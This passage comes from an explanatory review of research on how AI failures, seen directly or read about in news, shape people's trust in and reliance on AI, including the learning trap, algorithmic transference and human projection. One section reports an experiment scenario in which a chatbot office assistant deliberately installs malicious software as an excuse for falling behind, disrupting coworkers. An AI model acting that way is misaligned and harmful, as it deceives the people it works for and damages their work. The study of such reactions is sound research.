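Their follow-up, with 80 people in the analysis, also measured behaviour. Participants judged whether a pattern of squares was more blue or more orange, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell by the same amount for the other half. Stated trust stayed flat in both groups. But when people disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically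 significant alone, but the difference between them was.

This could happen even if people noticed no change in the aid. The experimenters never told them which answers were right. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time without help. She will be wrong in 30% of her disagreements with an aid that is no better than a coin toss, and in all of her disagreements with a perfect aid. If she feels less sure of her wrong answers than of her right ones, she will switch more often with the better aid, even if her opinion of it never changes. She would then be relying on the aid selectively without having learned anything about it. Holland and colleagues counted switches whether or not the aid was right, so their measure cannot confirm this.

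Feedback did not repair trust either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance, but their trust depended on how reliable the aid had been at the start and did not adjust when its reliability later changed.

### The learning trap

Participants in these experiments had to keep looking at the aid's advice. Outside the laboratory, people can stop using a system that disappoints them, and then they never see whether it improves. Jerker Denrell and James March described this problem in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

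A group of people can become too pessimistic about an AI even if each of them judges the evidence fairly, because those who give up early don't see the later answers that would correct their estimates. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong. Each of them checks five answers and gives up for good if two or more are wrong. About 263 people give up, and on average 45% of the answers they checked were wrong. The other 737 carry on and eventually learn that the true error rate is 20%. The average estimate across all 1,000 people settles at about 27%. If the company later halves the error rate, only the 737 who still use the chatbot will find out.

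Users who trust a chatbot too much are more likely to correct their opinion than those who trust it too little and stop using it, because they keep encountering its errors. This works only if they notice the errors. A user who never checks the chatbot's references may accept invented ones for years.

People who think that AI cannot improve have little reason to try it again after seeing it fail. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants whether a human or a formula was better at learning from mistakes, the average answers ranged from 3.7 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant that the human was much better. That view was reasonable for a formula that stayed the same, but it is a poor guide to chatbots, whose underlying models keep changing.

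Evidence that an algorithm is improving may help restore trust in it. Sun (2020), in *Algorithm Correction Appreciation*, reports an experiment in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, but trusted it again when both they and the algorithm could learn from their errors. *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* cites work in which regular feedback on an algorithm's success rate gradually made people less averse to it. People who have given up on a chatbot get no such feedback unless they try it again or someone else provides it.

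### Failures that people only read about

The participants in Jones-Jang and Park's *How do people react to AI failure?* (2023) were closer to news readers, because they read about a bad outcome instead of watching one. The first of its two experiments had a final sample of 541 American adults. Some read about a patient who died after brain surgery, and others read that they had themselves lost a lawsuit over stolen savings. The story attributed the decision either to humans or to an AI "robot" doctor or jury. On a five-point fairness scale, participants rated the AI 2.28 and the humans 2.72.

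People rated the AI more harshly when they felt that it had not performed as consistently as they expect machines to. They also thought that it had less control over the outcome than a human would, which made them more lenient, but this effect was smaller in this experiment. Jones-Jang and Park measured fairness rather than reliance, however, and neither story established that anyone had made an error, since a patient can die after competent surgery and a jury can be right to reject a claim.

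Experiments on first-hand experience of AI mistakes are a weak guide to how strongly people will react to the news. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw 15 forecasts, including good ones, and their estimates of the model's accuracy improved. A news reader sees one failure and none of the successes, so her estimate could easily get worse. Yang and colleagues found that a wrong recommendation reduced trust less when the participant still got the final answer right. Readers lose nothing when an AI fails someone else, so they might react more mildly than the person affected. But if Müller-Trede and colleagues are right about blatant mistakes, the easily proved failures that journalists favour could put people off more than the ordinary errors they come across themselves.

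These experiments also cannot show whether a news story makes people more selective. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers became more selective, but they received pay and feedback, which news stories don't provide.

Prior experience probably matters too. Most laboratory participants had first encountered the system only minutes before it failed, whereas many people who read about AI failures have used chatbots for years. A reader who has never tried one has no experience of her own to compare with the story. If the story persuades her not to start, she is in the learning trap even though she has never seen an error herself.

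## Do people blame all AI for one system's failure?

Someone who reads about one AI system's failure may start to expect failures from other systems too. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested for this in *Algorithmic Transference*, using 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. They found that people generalize from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than they do from one person's failure to another person, an effect they named algorithmic transference.

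### A benefits error in Arkansas

In Study 1a, 205 people read a story adapted from an article in The Verge about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who had been getting 56 hours of home care a week from a state program. In 2016 the state recalculated her needs and cut her care to 32 hours a week without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and others read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for the state of Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

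The result was similar in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans, who read about errors in Britain's welfare system and then rated Arkansas (4.81 against 4.30). It was also similar among 202 people who had trained or worked in technology. They read about a false fraud accusation in Michigan and rated their own state (5.30 against 4.78).

In all three studies, the two averages differed modestly, by about 0.35 standard deviations. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

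### Why algorithms might seem alike

Longoni and colleagues draw their explanation from social psychology. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, and they don't count algorithms as part of their own group. If all algorithms seem much the same, people can take one algorithm's failure as evidence about the rest.

Study 2 tested this with 502 people, who read that either an algorithm or an employee in Michigan had gotten most of their unemployment benefit calculations wrong. Participants rated the chance of errors in Arkansas at 5.44 for an algorithm and 4.77 for a person. They also rated algorithms that do this kind of work as more similar to one another (5.60) than people who do it (4.46). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference is explained by an intermediate factor, attributed 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors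 to perceived similarity. The remaining 0.19 could have been due to chance. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the errors, so some may have called algorithms similar to be consistent with their prediction that Arkansas's would probably fail too.

Participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalized as much as those who scored low. But in Study 4, people who were less comfortable with new technology showed a larger gap between how much they generalized from an algorithm's failure and from a human's, while those who were most comfortable showed no reliable gap.

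Study 3 is better evidence for the proposed cause because it changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read a note explaining that states use different contractors, whose algorithms "share very few similarities". The note lowered the rating for Arkansas's algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, and the lower rating was no longer significantly different from the rating for a person.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. In its four experiments, people again generalized more from AI errors than from comparable human errors, which the paper attributes to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. Telling people how systems differ should help if they think all AI is alike, but showing them that a system has improved should help more if they think AI cannot learn. Both beliefs could also contribute.

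### Is it overgeneralizing?

Longoni and colleagues compared reactions to an algorithm's failure with reactions to a human's failure. Neither reaction shows how much people should generalize from a failure, so the evidence doesn't establish the claim in their article's subtitle that people "overgeneralize" AI failures.

Everyone in Studies 1a to 1c read about a failure, so we don't know what people would have said about Kentucky beforehand. Suppose they would have rated an algorithm 5.0 and a person 4.5. Then both stories raised expectations of error by about the same amount, and most of the gap between 5.32 and 4.84 existed before anyone read them. This would also fit the link with discomfort about technology, since people who dislike technology probably expect algorithms to make more mistakes even before reading about a failure.

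Studies 2, 3 and 5 partly address the problem. Participants first read that 35% to 40% of benefits calculations are inaccurate, which Longoni and colleagues intended to rule out different prior expectations. But the figure covers benefits calculations in general, so participants could accept it and still assume that algorithms make more than their share of the errors.

In Study 3, the note about contractors did not claim that algorithms were any more accurate, so it gave participants no obvious reason to revise a general belief that algorithms are error-prone. Their ratings fell anyway, which suggests that they had been drawing an inference from the Michigan story. Participants may also have guessed from such an emphatic note what answer the researchers wanted.

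Study 5 is weaker evidence, although the gap also disappeared there. Participants rated an algorithm working alone at 5.39, a person at 4.60, and an algorithm assisting a person who makes the final decision at 4.30. But the third arrangement is a different system, and people might expect fewer errors when a person reviews the calculations, even if they had never heard of Michigan's failure.

A study with a no-failure group would show how far people generalize, but we would still need to know how far they should. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all benefits algorithms get 60% of cases wrong and the other half get 15% wrong. The average is 37.5%, which is within the range that participants read. A reader learns that Michigan's algorithm is one of those that get 60% wrong. If she is sure that Arkansas uses unrelated software, she should still expect 37.5% of its calculations to be wrong.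 If she thinks there is a 30% chance that both states use the same software, she should expect about 44%. If clerks had the same error rates, news of a bad clerk in Michigan should leave her estimate for a clerk in Arkansas at about 37.5%, because two states are very unlikely to share a clerk.

A reasonable person would therefore generalize more from algorithms than from people whenever algorithms are more likely to share a fault. An estimate well above 44% would be an overgeneralization, but we can't identify such estimates from answers on a seven-point scale from "unlikely" to "likely".

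Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies hire various contractors or build their own systems, so the algorithms probably aren't very similar. This is a fair point about the benefits software in their stories, but it is less convincing for products built on the same few language models, given the evidence on correlated errors. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* also describes the concern that shared data and models can make different systems fail the same people.

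### Would people stop applying for benefits?

Generalizing from a failure can harm people if it deters them from using services they need. In Studies 6a to 6c, participants imagined needing a public service and rated how likely they were to apply for it, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely).

| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
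| Cash assistance for families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 |

People were less willing to apply after reading about an algorithm's failure, although the average stayed on the "likely" side of the scale for both kinds of benefits. These studies lacked a no-failure group, so some participants may have already preferred a human official.

Longoni and colleagues' mediation analyses suggest that expected errors explained only part of the gap, about 25% for disability benefits, 30% for family assistance and 24% for consumer protection. Many people may object to having a machine decide their case even if it is accurate, and telling them that algorithms differ would do little to change their minds. We also don't know how many people would give up a benefit they needed, because nobody in the studies had one at stake.

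### When a chatbot behaves badly

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the kind of comparison group that Longoni and colleagues lacked. It studied moral spillover, in which one agent's wrongdoing changes people's moral opinion of others like it. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to create an excuse for falling behind, and the damage disrupted its coworkers' work. In the neutral version, it installed ordinary software and did its job.

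Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do wrong things, such as breaking the law despite orders not to, and how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to do them. A second experiment with 684 people used almost the same story but asked about all AIs and all humans. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher means more likely to do wrong.

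| Who acted | That assistant, neutral → immoral act | The wider group, neutral → immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (first experiment) | 2.63 → 4.53 | Chatbot assistants: 2.74 → 3.93 |
| Human (first experiment) | 2.67 → 5.30 | Human assistants: 2.67 → 3.49 |
| AI (second experiment) | 2.38 → 5.17 | All AIs: 2.51 → 3.61 |
| Human (second experiment) | 2.70 → 5.58 | All humans: 4.05 → 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one chatbot's misconduct clearly lowered people's opinion of chatbots in general. But a human assistant's misconduct also lowered people's opinion of human assistants, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The double standard in the paper's title appeared only in the second experiment, where an AI's immoral act lowered opinions of all AIs but a human's had no detectable effect on opinions of all humans.

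In the second experiment, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal, widened the group from assistants to all AIs or all humans, and had everyone rate both groups. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell whether the name is why people no longer blamed other humans. Widening the group could easily explain the result by itself, since one dishonest secretary is weak evidence about all humans.

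People also have a lifetime of evidence about other humans and much less about AI, so one more case should change their opinion of humans less than their opinion of AI. Even after the immoral act, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong (3.61) than humans in general (4.15).

These experiments concern deliberate wrongdoing, which reflects on a system's purpose more than on its performance. People may generalize differently from mistakes, such as an invented court case. Still, comparison with the neutral version shows that reading about the misconduct changed opinions of other AIs. Longoni and colleagues' first three studies could not establish this for errors.

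### One faulty gauge

Researchers who study pilots and other operators had already asked a similar question about machines that work side by side. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. Operators with component-specific trust judge each aid on its own record, while those with system-wide trust judge the aids together, so a fault in one lowers their trust in the other.

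Keller and Rice reported in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009) that people who had a perfectly reliable aid next to an unreliable one tended to treat the two as a unit, a sign of system-wide trust. This is a clearer mistake than any in the benefits studies, because the researchers knew how reliable each aid was.

Suppose a drone operator has one aid that is always right and another that is right 70% of the time. If she expects each to be right 85% of the time, she is calibrated on average, but she will double-check the better aid too often and the worse one too rarely. Lee and See would say her trust lacks functional specificity. She may have been too busy flying the drone to track each aid separately, so a user with more time might do better.

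The same problem can arise in a car. If the adaptive cruise control fails, a driver might lose trust in that feature alone or in the lane-keeping system too. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, wrote that it was unresolved whether users make this distinction, and explored humanlike design as a way to encourage it. The idea fits Longoni and colleagues' explanation, since people expect humans to differ from one another.

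When one part of a system fails, it is sometimes reasonable to trust the other parts less. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave 392 people in the United States and India a scenario in which the automated oxygen masks on a commercial flight had failed, to see whether distrust would spread to the plane's other aids and to people. A passenger on that flight would learn something about the airline's maintenance as well as the masks. If she also doubts the people responsible for the plane, she may be blaming the airline rather than automation.

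### Do rival companies share the blame?

Stories about AI failures usually name a company, but readers could also blame its competitors or AI in general. According to *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* (Wang and Laufer, 2025), blame spreads when people readily connect two organizations and also see the crisis as a symptom of a wider problem. Organizations are easier to connect if they are in the same industry or advertise their use of AI.

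Wang and Laufer's examples include Sports Illustrated, which published AI-generated articles under fake author profiles in 2023. Other media companies that used AI, such as BuzzFeed, then came under scrutiny. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, also lists losing trust in other AI systems as one way consumers react to a failure. But Wang and Laufer chose their cases to illustrate spillover, so we can't use them to estimate how often blame stays with one company.

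Longoni and colleagues compared algorithms with brands in one experiment with 299 people. After a scandal over benefits errors, participants rated the chance of similar errors at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Blaming "AI" in a headline may therefore spread distrust further than blaming a company. However, participants assumed that people had made most of the brand's decisions, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when the brand is OpenAI and the product is itself an AI.

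Surveys show that people distinguish between AI companies. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, tracked net trust, which is the share of Americans who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust fell by 5.5 points for xAI and 2.2 for OpenAI, but rose by 1.4 for Anthropic and 6 for Google's Gemini.

If people blamed every company equally for each failure, these ratings should have moved more closely together. Some blame may still have spread, because seven of the ten leading brands lost trust, and Gemini might have gained even more without its rivals' troubles. The figures also reflect everything else the companies did that year. Around three quarters of Americans did not know or had no opinion of companies such as Anthropic and xAI, so many people are unlikely to have had a separate opinion of each.

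*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found a similar mixture. Between 35% and 37% of each major platform's users said they trusted AI broadly. Yet when people ranked the platforms by trust, they put Claude above ChatGPT by 59% to 41%, and ChatGPT above Gemini by 60% to 40%. A ranking forces people to choose even if they see little difference, so these numbers don't show how much more they trust one platform than another.

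Investors seem to mostly blame the company involved. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examined AI incidents at five American firms. Their shares lost an average of 21% in the short term, after allowing for what the shares would normally have done, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. Five firms are a small sample, and investors care about lawsuits and lost customers as well as whether the AI works.

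None of these studies randomly assigned people to read about one AI company's failure and then measured how they used a competitor's product. A good test would give some people a story about a ChatGPT error and others an unrelated story, then have everyone answer questions using Gemini, which would get some answers wrong. If those who read about the error rejected more of both Gemini's right and wrong answers, distrust would have spread to Gemini without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

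## Do people learn which tasks AI fails at?

When an AI system fails at one task, people can also come to distrust it on tasks it does well. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes a challenge in which people asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The chatbots often recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Some sceptics took this as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent.

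If a new colleague seriously gave that answer, we would hesitate to let him check a contract. The same inference about a chatbot is sound only if chatbots that fail easy tasks also tend to fail hard ones. Users need to know where AI fails to rely on it selectively, and their experience of people may be a poor guide to that.

### The uneven abilities of AI

Researchers often call AI's abilities "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes an AI that is highly accurate on some tasks and often wrong on others, and users can't tell at first which are which. Its usefulness therefore depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the tasks it does reliably. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar.

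Current models fail at some things that almost anyone can do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, including counting tasks. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5%, although it ranks high in reasoning and coding.

AI also has weaknesses that are largely unrelated to how hard people find a task. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports a test of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 same-day news questions in February 2026. Many of the chatbots answered over 90% correctly, but they did worse in Hindi and when a question's premise was slightly wrong. An English speaker who asks well-informed questions might never discover either weakness.

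Knowing which tasks one AI fails at only roughly predicts which tasks another will fail at. On the roughly 100 programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that it is also hard to predict what models will fail at, or why.

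### Judging AI as if it were a person

Someone who can't see where an AI is weak may fall back on what she knows about people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection, and they break it down into two assumptions. The first is that anyone who attempts tasks in a field such as mathematics has a single level of ability there, which affects their chances on every task. The second is that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. People can hold the second assumption to a greater or lesser degree:

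perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The parameter λ measures how much a person judges a task's difficulty for AI by human standards, from 0 (they see its actual difficulty for the AI) to 1 (they rely entirely on human standards).

An invented example shows why these assumptions make an easy mistake so damaging. Suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one solves 80% and 20%. We see one result and apply Bayes' rule.

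| What we see | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Chance that the solver is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 20% | 75% |

Before seeing any of its results, we would give the solver a 40% chance on a new hard problem. That falls to 33% if it fails another hard problem, and to 24% if it fails an easy one. Giving more weight to the easy failure makes sense for a schoolchild. But if an AI's errors are unrelated to what people find difficult, its failure on an easy problem should lower our estimate no more than its failure on a hard one.

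Dreyfuss and Raux tested for projection with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its accuracy was no lower on problems people found harder. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person.

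People expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, but its accuracy did not vary with difficulty. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Difficulty affected their predictions about ChatGPT half as strongly as it affected their predictions about a person.

Participants next predicted how the solver would do on one of the hardest problems, saw its result on a different problem, and revised their prediction. The regression results imply that failing an easy problem lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. Solving a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. Impressive successes may therefore distort people's expectations of AI more than embarrassing failures do.

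Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5, and its results on school mathematics don't show how they perform. The finding is about people, who used human difficulty to predict GPT-3.5's performance even though the two were unrelated. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this irrational. Someone who knows little about an AI needs a starting assumption, and projecting human difficulty onto it works well when the AI does worse on the tasks people find harder.

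### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing choices

A selective user gives AI the tasks it does better and keeps the rest. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who projects fully can't settle on this arrangement. They also tested projection in an experiment where people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The table shows the average number of correct answers each way of dividing the work would produce on ten easy and ten hard problems.

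| Who does the work | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People do everything | 10.1 |
| AI does only the easy problems | 8.9 |
| AI does only the hard problems | 14.4 |
| AI does everything | 13.2 |

A manager who fully projects might start with the best arrangement, using AI only for hard problems. She sees it solve 66% of them, far more than people do. Because she treats ability as a single quantity, she expects AI to do even better on easy problems and hands those over too. It also solves only 66% of those, which is fewer than people do. But she looks for the one level of ability that best fits all the results, and the AI's large lead on hard problems can outweigh its smaller deficit on easy ones, so she may keep using it for both.

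If she had started by using AI only for easy problems, she would have seen it do worse than people and concluded that it was worse at everything. She would then have stopped using it and never seen how well it does on hard problems. This is the learning trap again. Not using AI at all is the worse mistake here, since it loses 4.3 of 14.4 right answers, while using AI for everything loses 1.2.

In the experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either a random person or the AI, and saw whether each answer was right. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each type. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, it was a "black box", which the researchers described without any human references, expecting this to make people project less.

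With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% with the black box. The best choice was to use AI only for hard problems, which 55% did with Morgan and 73% did with the black box. Unlike most of the studies so far, this one could distinguish selective reliance from a general drop in reliance. Greater wariness alone should have led more people to refuse the AI altogether, but it wouldn't explain why more of them divided the work correctly.

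However, the groups were small, and the difference in full adoption was only about 11 people. In an earlier sample of 309, full adoption was also lower with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of improvement to participants misjudging which set of problems people found harder. They labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample, so the improvement there may depend on clear task labels.

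Even with Morgan, most participants made the choice that full projection rules out. Many people can evidently learn where an AI is weak if they see 60 results with immediate feedback and the tasks are already sorted into two kinds. A news story reports one result, and readers have to decide for themselves what kind of task it represents.

### Useless answers to parents' questions

Dreyfuss and Raux's third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so when it misunderstands a question, it gives sound advice about something else. The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which users asked the same question and got equally useless answers, but one answer seemed to come from a more reasonable misunderstanding. In one pair, users asked which brand of car seat to buy. One answer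 explained where in the car to install the seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food.

The 905 participants, all parents or people expecting or trying to have a child, each read three helpful conversations and then two useless ones. Half saw the more reasonable misunderstandings and half saw the less reasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more after the less reasonable errors. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the less reasonable errors, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it.

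This experiment resembles news of an AI failure more than the other two do, because participants read about mistakes in other people's conversations. It also recorded what some of them did later. But it is harder to judge whether they overreacted than in the mathematics experiment. Both groups read about the same chatbot, with the same accuracy, but they didn't know how it worked. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food could well be worse at understanding questions than one that confuses brands with installation.

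The less reasonable errors may even be less dangerous. A hurried parent who asks about car seats will notice at once if the answer is about baby food, but she might mistake advice on installing a car seat for an answer to her question. The experiment measured only general willingness to use Dewey, so it can't show whether either group got better at recognising Dewey's useless answers.

### Does distrust carry over to harder tasks?

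Some of Dewey's errors were stranger than others, but the questions were similarly hard. In 2006, Madhavan and colleagues tested the effect of task difficulty in two experiments where people searched for targets with a much simpler automated aid. On difficult trials, people who had seen the aid fail on easy ones trusted it less and disagreed with it more often than people whose aid failed only on difficult ones. The first group also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall.

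This is direct evidence that distrust can spread from easy tasks to hard ones and make people less accurate. However, people may have been reacting to how obvious the error was, since the missed target was in plain view. Madhavan and colleagues suggested telling operators about an aid's specific limitations so they could better judge when to rely on it and when to rely on themselves.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference using questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

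For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. A model's answer about a television sitcom, for instance, has little bearing on whether it can do arithmetic. This pattern counts against the idea that one failure makes people cynical about AI in general. Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation is that people expect AI to have separate abilities in separate fields, and project within each one.

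Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. A model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the judgements predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that seeing an AI correctly answer a basic question about colour would probably not change anyone's view of how the AI would do on complex chemistry, but that seeing a wrong answer might. Human projection implies this pattern, since nearly everyone passes an easy test, so failing one reveals more about a person's ability than passing it.

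These inferences seem to be more accurate about people than about AI. In a smaller comparison of 585 pairs of chemistry and logic questions, participants saw an answer without knowing whether it came from a person or a language model. Their confidence matched later performance more closely when the answer came from a person. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan said that language models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". He also thought that people might get better at judging them with experience.

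Vafa and colleagues also concluded that more capable models can induce false confidence. Among eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a user would rely on any answer she thought more likely right than wrong, but worst when she required 99% confidence. This part of the evidence is thin because the models' scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the calculation used beliefs that the trained model had predicted rather than people's actual decisions.

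### What people would pay to use an imperfect AI

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that people penalize AI more for easy mistakes than for hard ones. In the study, 577 participants watched an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others saw it fail on the most complex.

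Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on eight more diagrams. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, earning $0.50 if it succeeded. The best strategy under this rule is to bid exactly what a use is worth, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a price worth paying.

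Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but it made little difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. The average bid was $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, not a significant difference. Given the margin of error, easy errors could still have lowered bids by up to about $0.03 more than hard ones, or half the drop from seeing five errors instead of one.

Compared with hard errors, easy errors did significantly worsen participants' survey answers about how useful they expect AI to be. They also lowered the bids of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least when the tool made five errors. Easy errors had no such effect on the bids of people who follow AI closely, who are presumably more likely to come across publicized failures. But Anthis and colleagues found this difference between the groups in an exploratory analysis, so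 it needs confirmation.

The number of examples may explain why the results of this experiment and the mathematics one conflict. Dreyfuss and Raux showed a single result to people, who had to guess what it implied for other problems. Anthis and colleagues showed ten results, mostly in order of difficulty, followed by a summary. They offer a similar explanation, that people may accept an AI with weaknesses unlike a human's as long as they can see clearly what those weaknesses are. For example, we rely on calculators without hesitation even though they are superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation.

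If so, participants may have become more selective without changing their average bid across all eight diagrams. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones.

The bids also allow a rough check, which Anthis and colleagues don't make, on whether people relied on the tool as much as its record justified. If a tool works 90% of the time, a chance to win $0.50 with it is worth $0.45 to someone who cares only about the average payoff.

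| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value of one use | Average bid | Bid as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 84% |

People who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid as if they had only a 54% chance of winning. When the tool made five errors instead of one, the value of each use fell by $0.20, but the average bid fell by only $0.06. Participants seem to have relied too little on the most accurate tool and responded too little to differences in accuracy.

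The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well. If they all expected to succeed only 60% as often as the demonstrations did, that would explain the $0.27 bid after one error, but bids should then have fallen to $0.21 after three errors and $0.15 after five. Such doubts can therefore explain why bids were low, but not why they changed so little. People who were unsure what to bid may have picked something near the middle of the range, which would also make their bids vary too little.

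### From simple mistakes to hard tasks

Because news coverage favours failures that are easy to prove, readers will tend to hear about mistakes on tasks that people find easy, such as the car wash question. If they assume that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI, they will lower their expectations for hard tasks too, including some that AI does well.

People may also seek out this kind of evidence. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) found that some users tested an AI on seemingly obvious moves before deciding how to work with it later. This is a sensible test because users can check the results, but they mainly learn how the AI handles obvious moves.

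When a model fails at a task people find easy, that is good evidence about harder tasks that need the same skill, but much weaker evidence about tasks that don't. An architect who learns that a model can't count objects in a picture should not let it count the windows on a floor plan, but she has much less reason to stop using it to write code if it does that well.

More usefully, a reader could also conclude from the car wash story that how easy a task seems to her doesn't tell her whether a chatbot will get it right. She would then check some simple answers she used to accept, and judge the chatbot's work on harder tasks by its record on those tasks. A reader who instead concludes that the chatbot is stupid might stop using it for the contract and miss a clause it would have found.

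## What has news of AI failures done to public trust and use?

Most people who heard about the car wash question never tried it on a chatbot themselves. Researchers can measure the effect of just reading about a failure by giving two groups different news items and comparing their opinions afterwards.

### News of an advance and news of a risk

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) studied 1,491 people from a panel that represents American adults. Everyone read three short items, on language, medicine and romance. Half read about AI: what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images, and chatbot companions such as Replika. The other half read about science without AI: how babies learn language from its rhythm, an mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of romantic love. After each item,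 participants rated their trust in the advance from 1 to 5.

People trusted the AI item less on all three topics, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in romance. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had read about AI would give the lower rating about 56% of the time in medicine and 87% of the time in romance.

None of these items was about a failure, and the medical one described AI succeeding. People can evidently trust AI less than other science without any bad news, so a low trust score needn't be a response to scandals. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show that learning about AI "decreases" trust, although the paper sometimes says it does. For the romance items, half the readers judged a product that simulates a partner and the other half judged a finding about dopamine, so much of that gap could be disapproval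 of chatbot partners.

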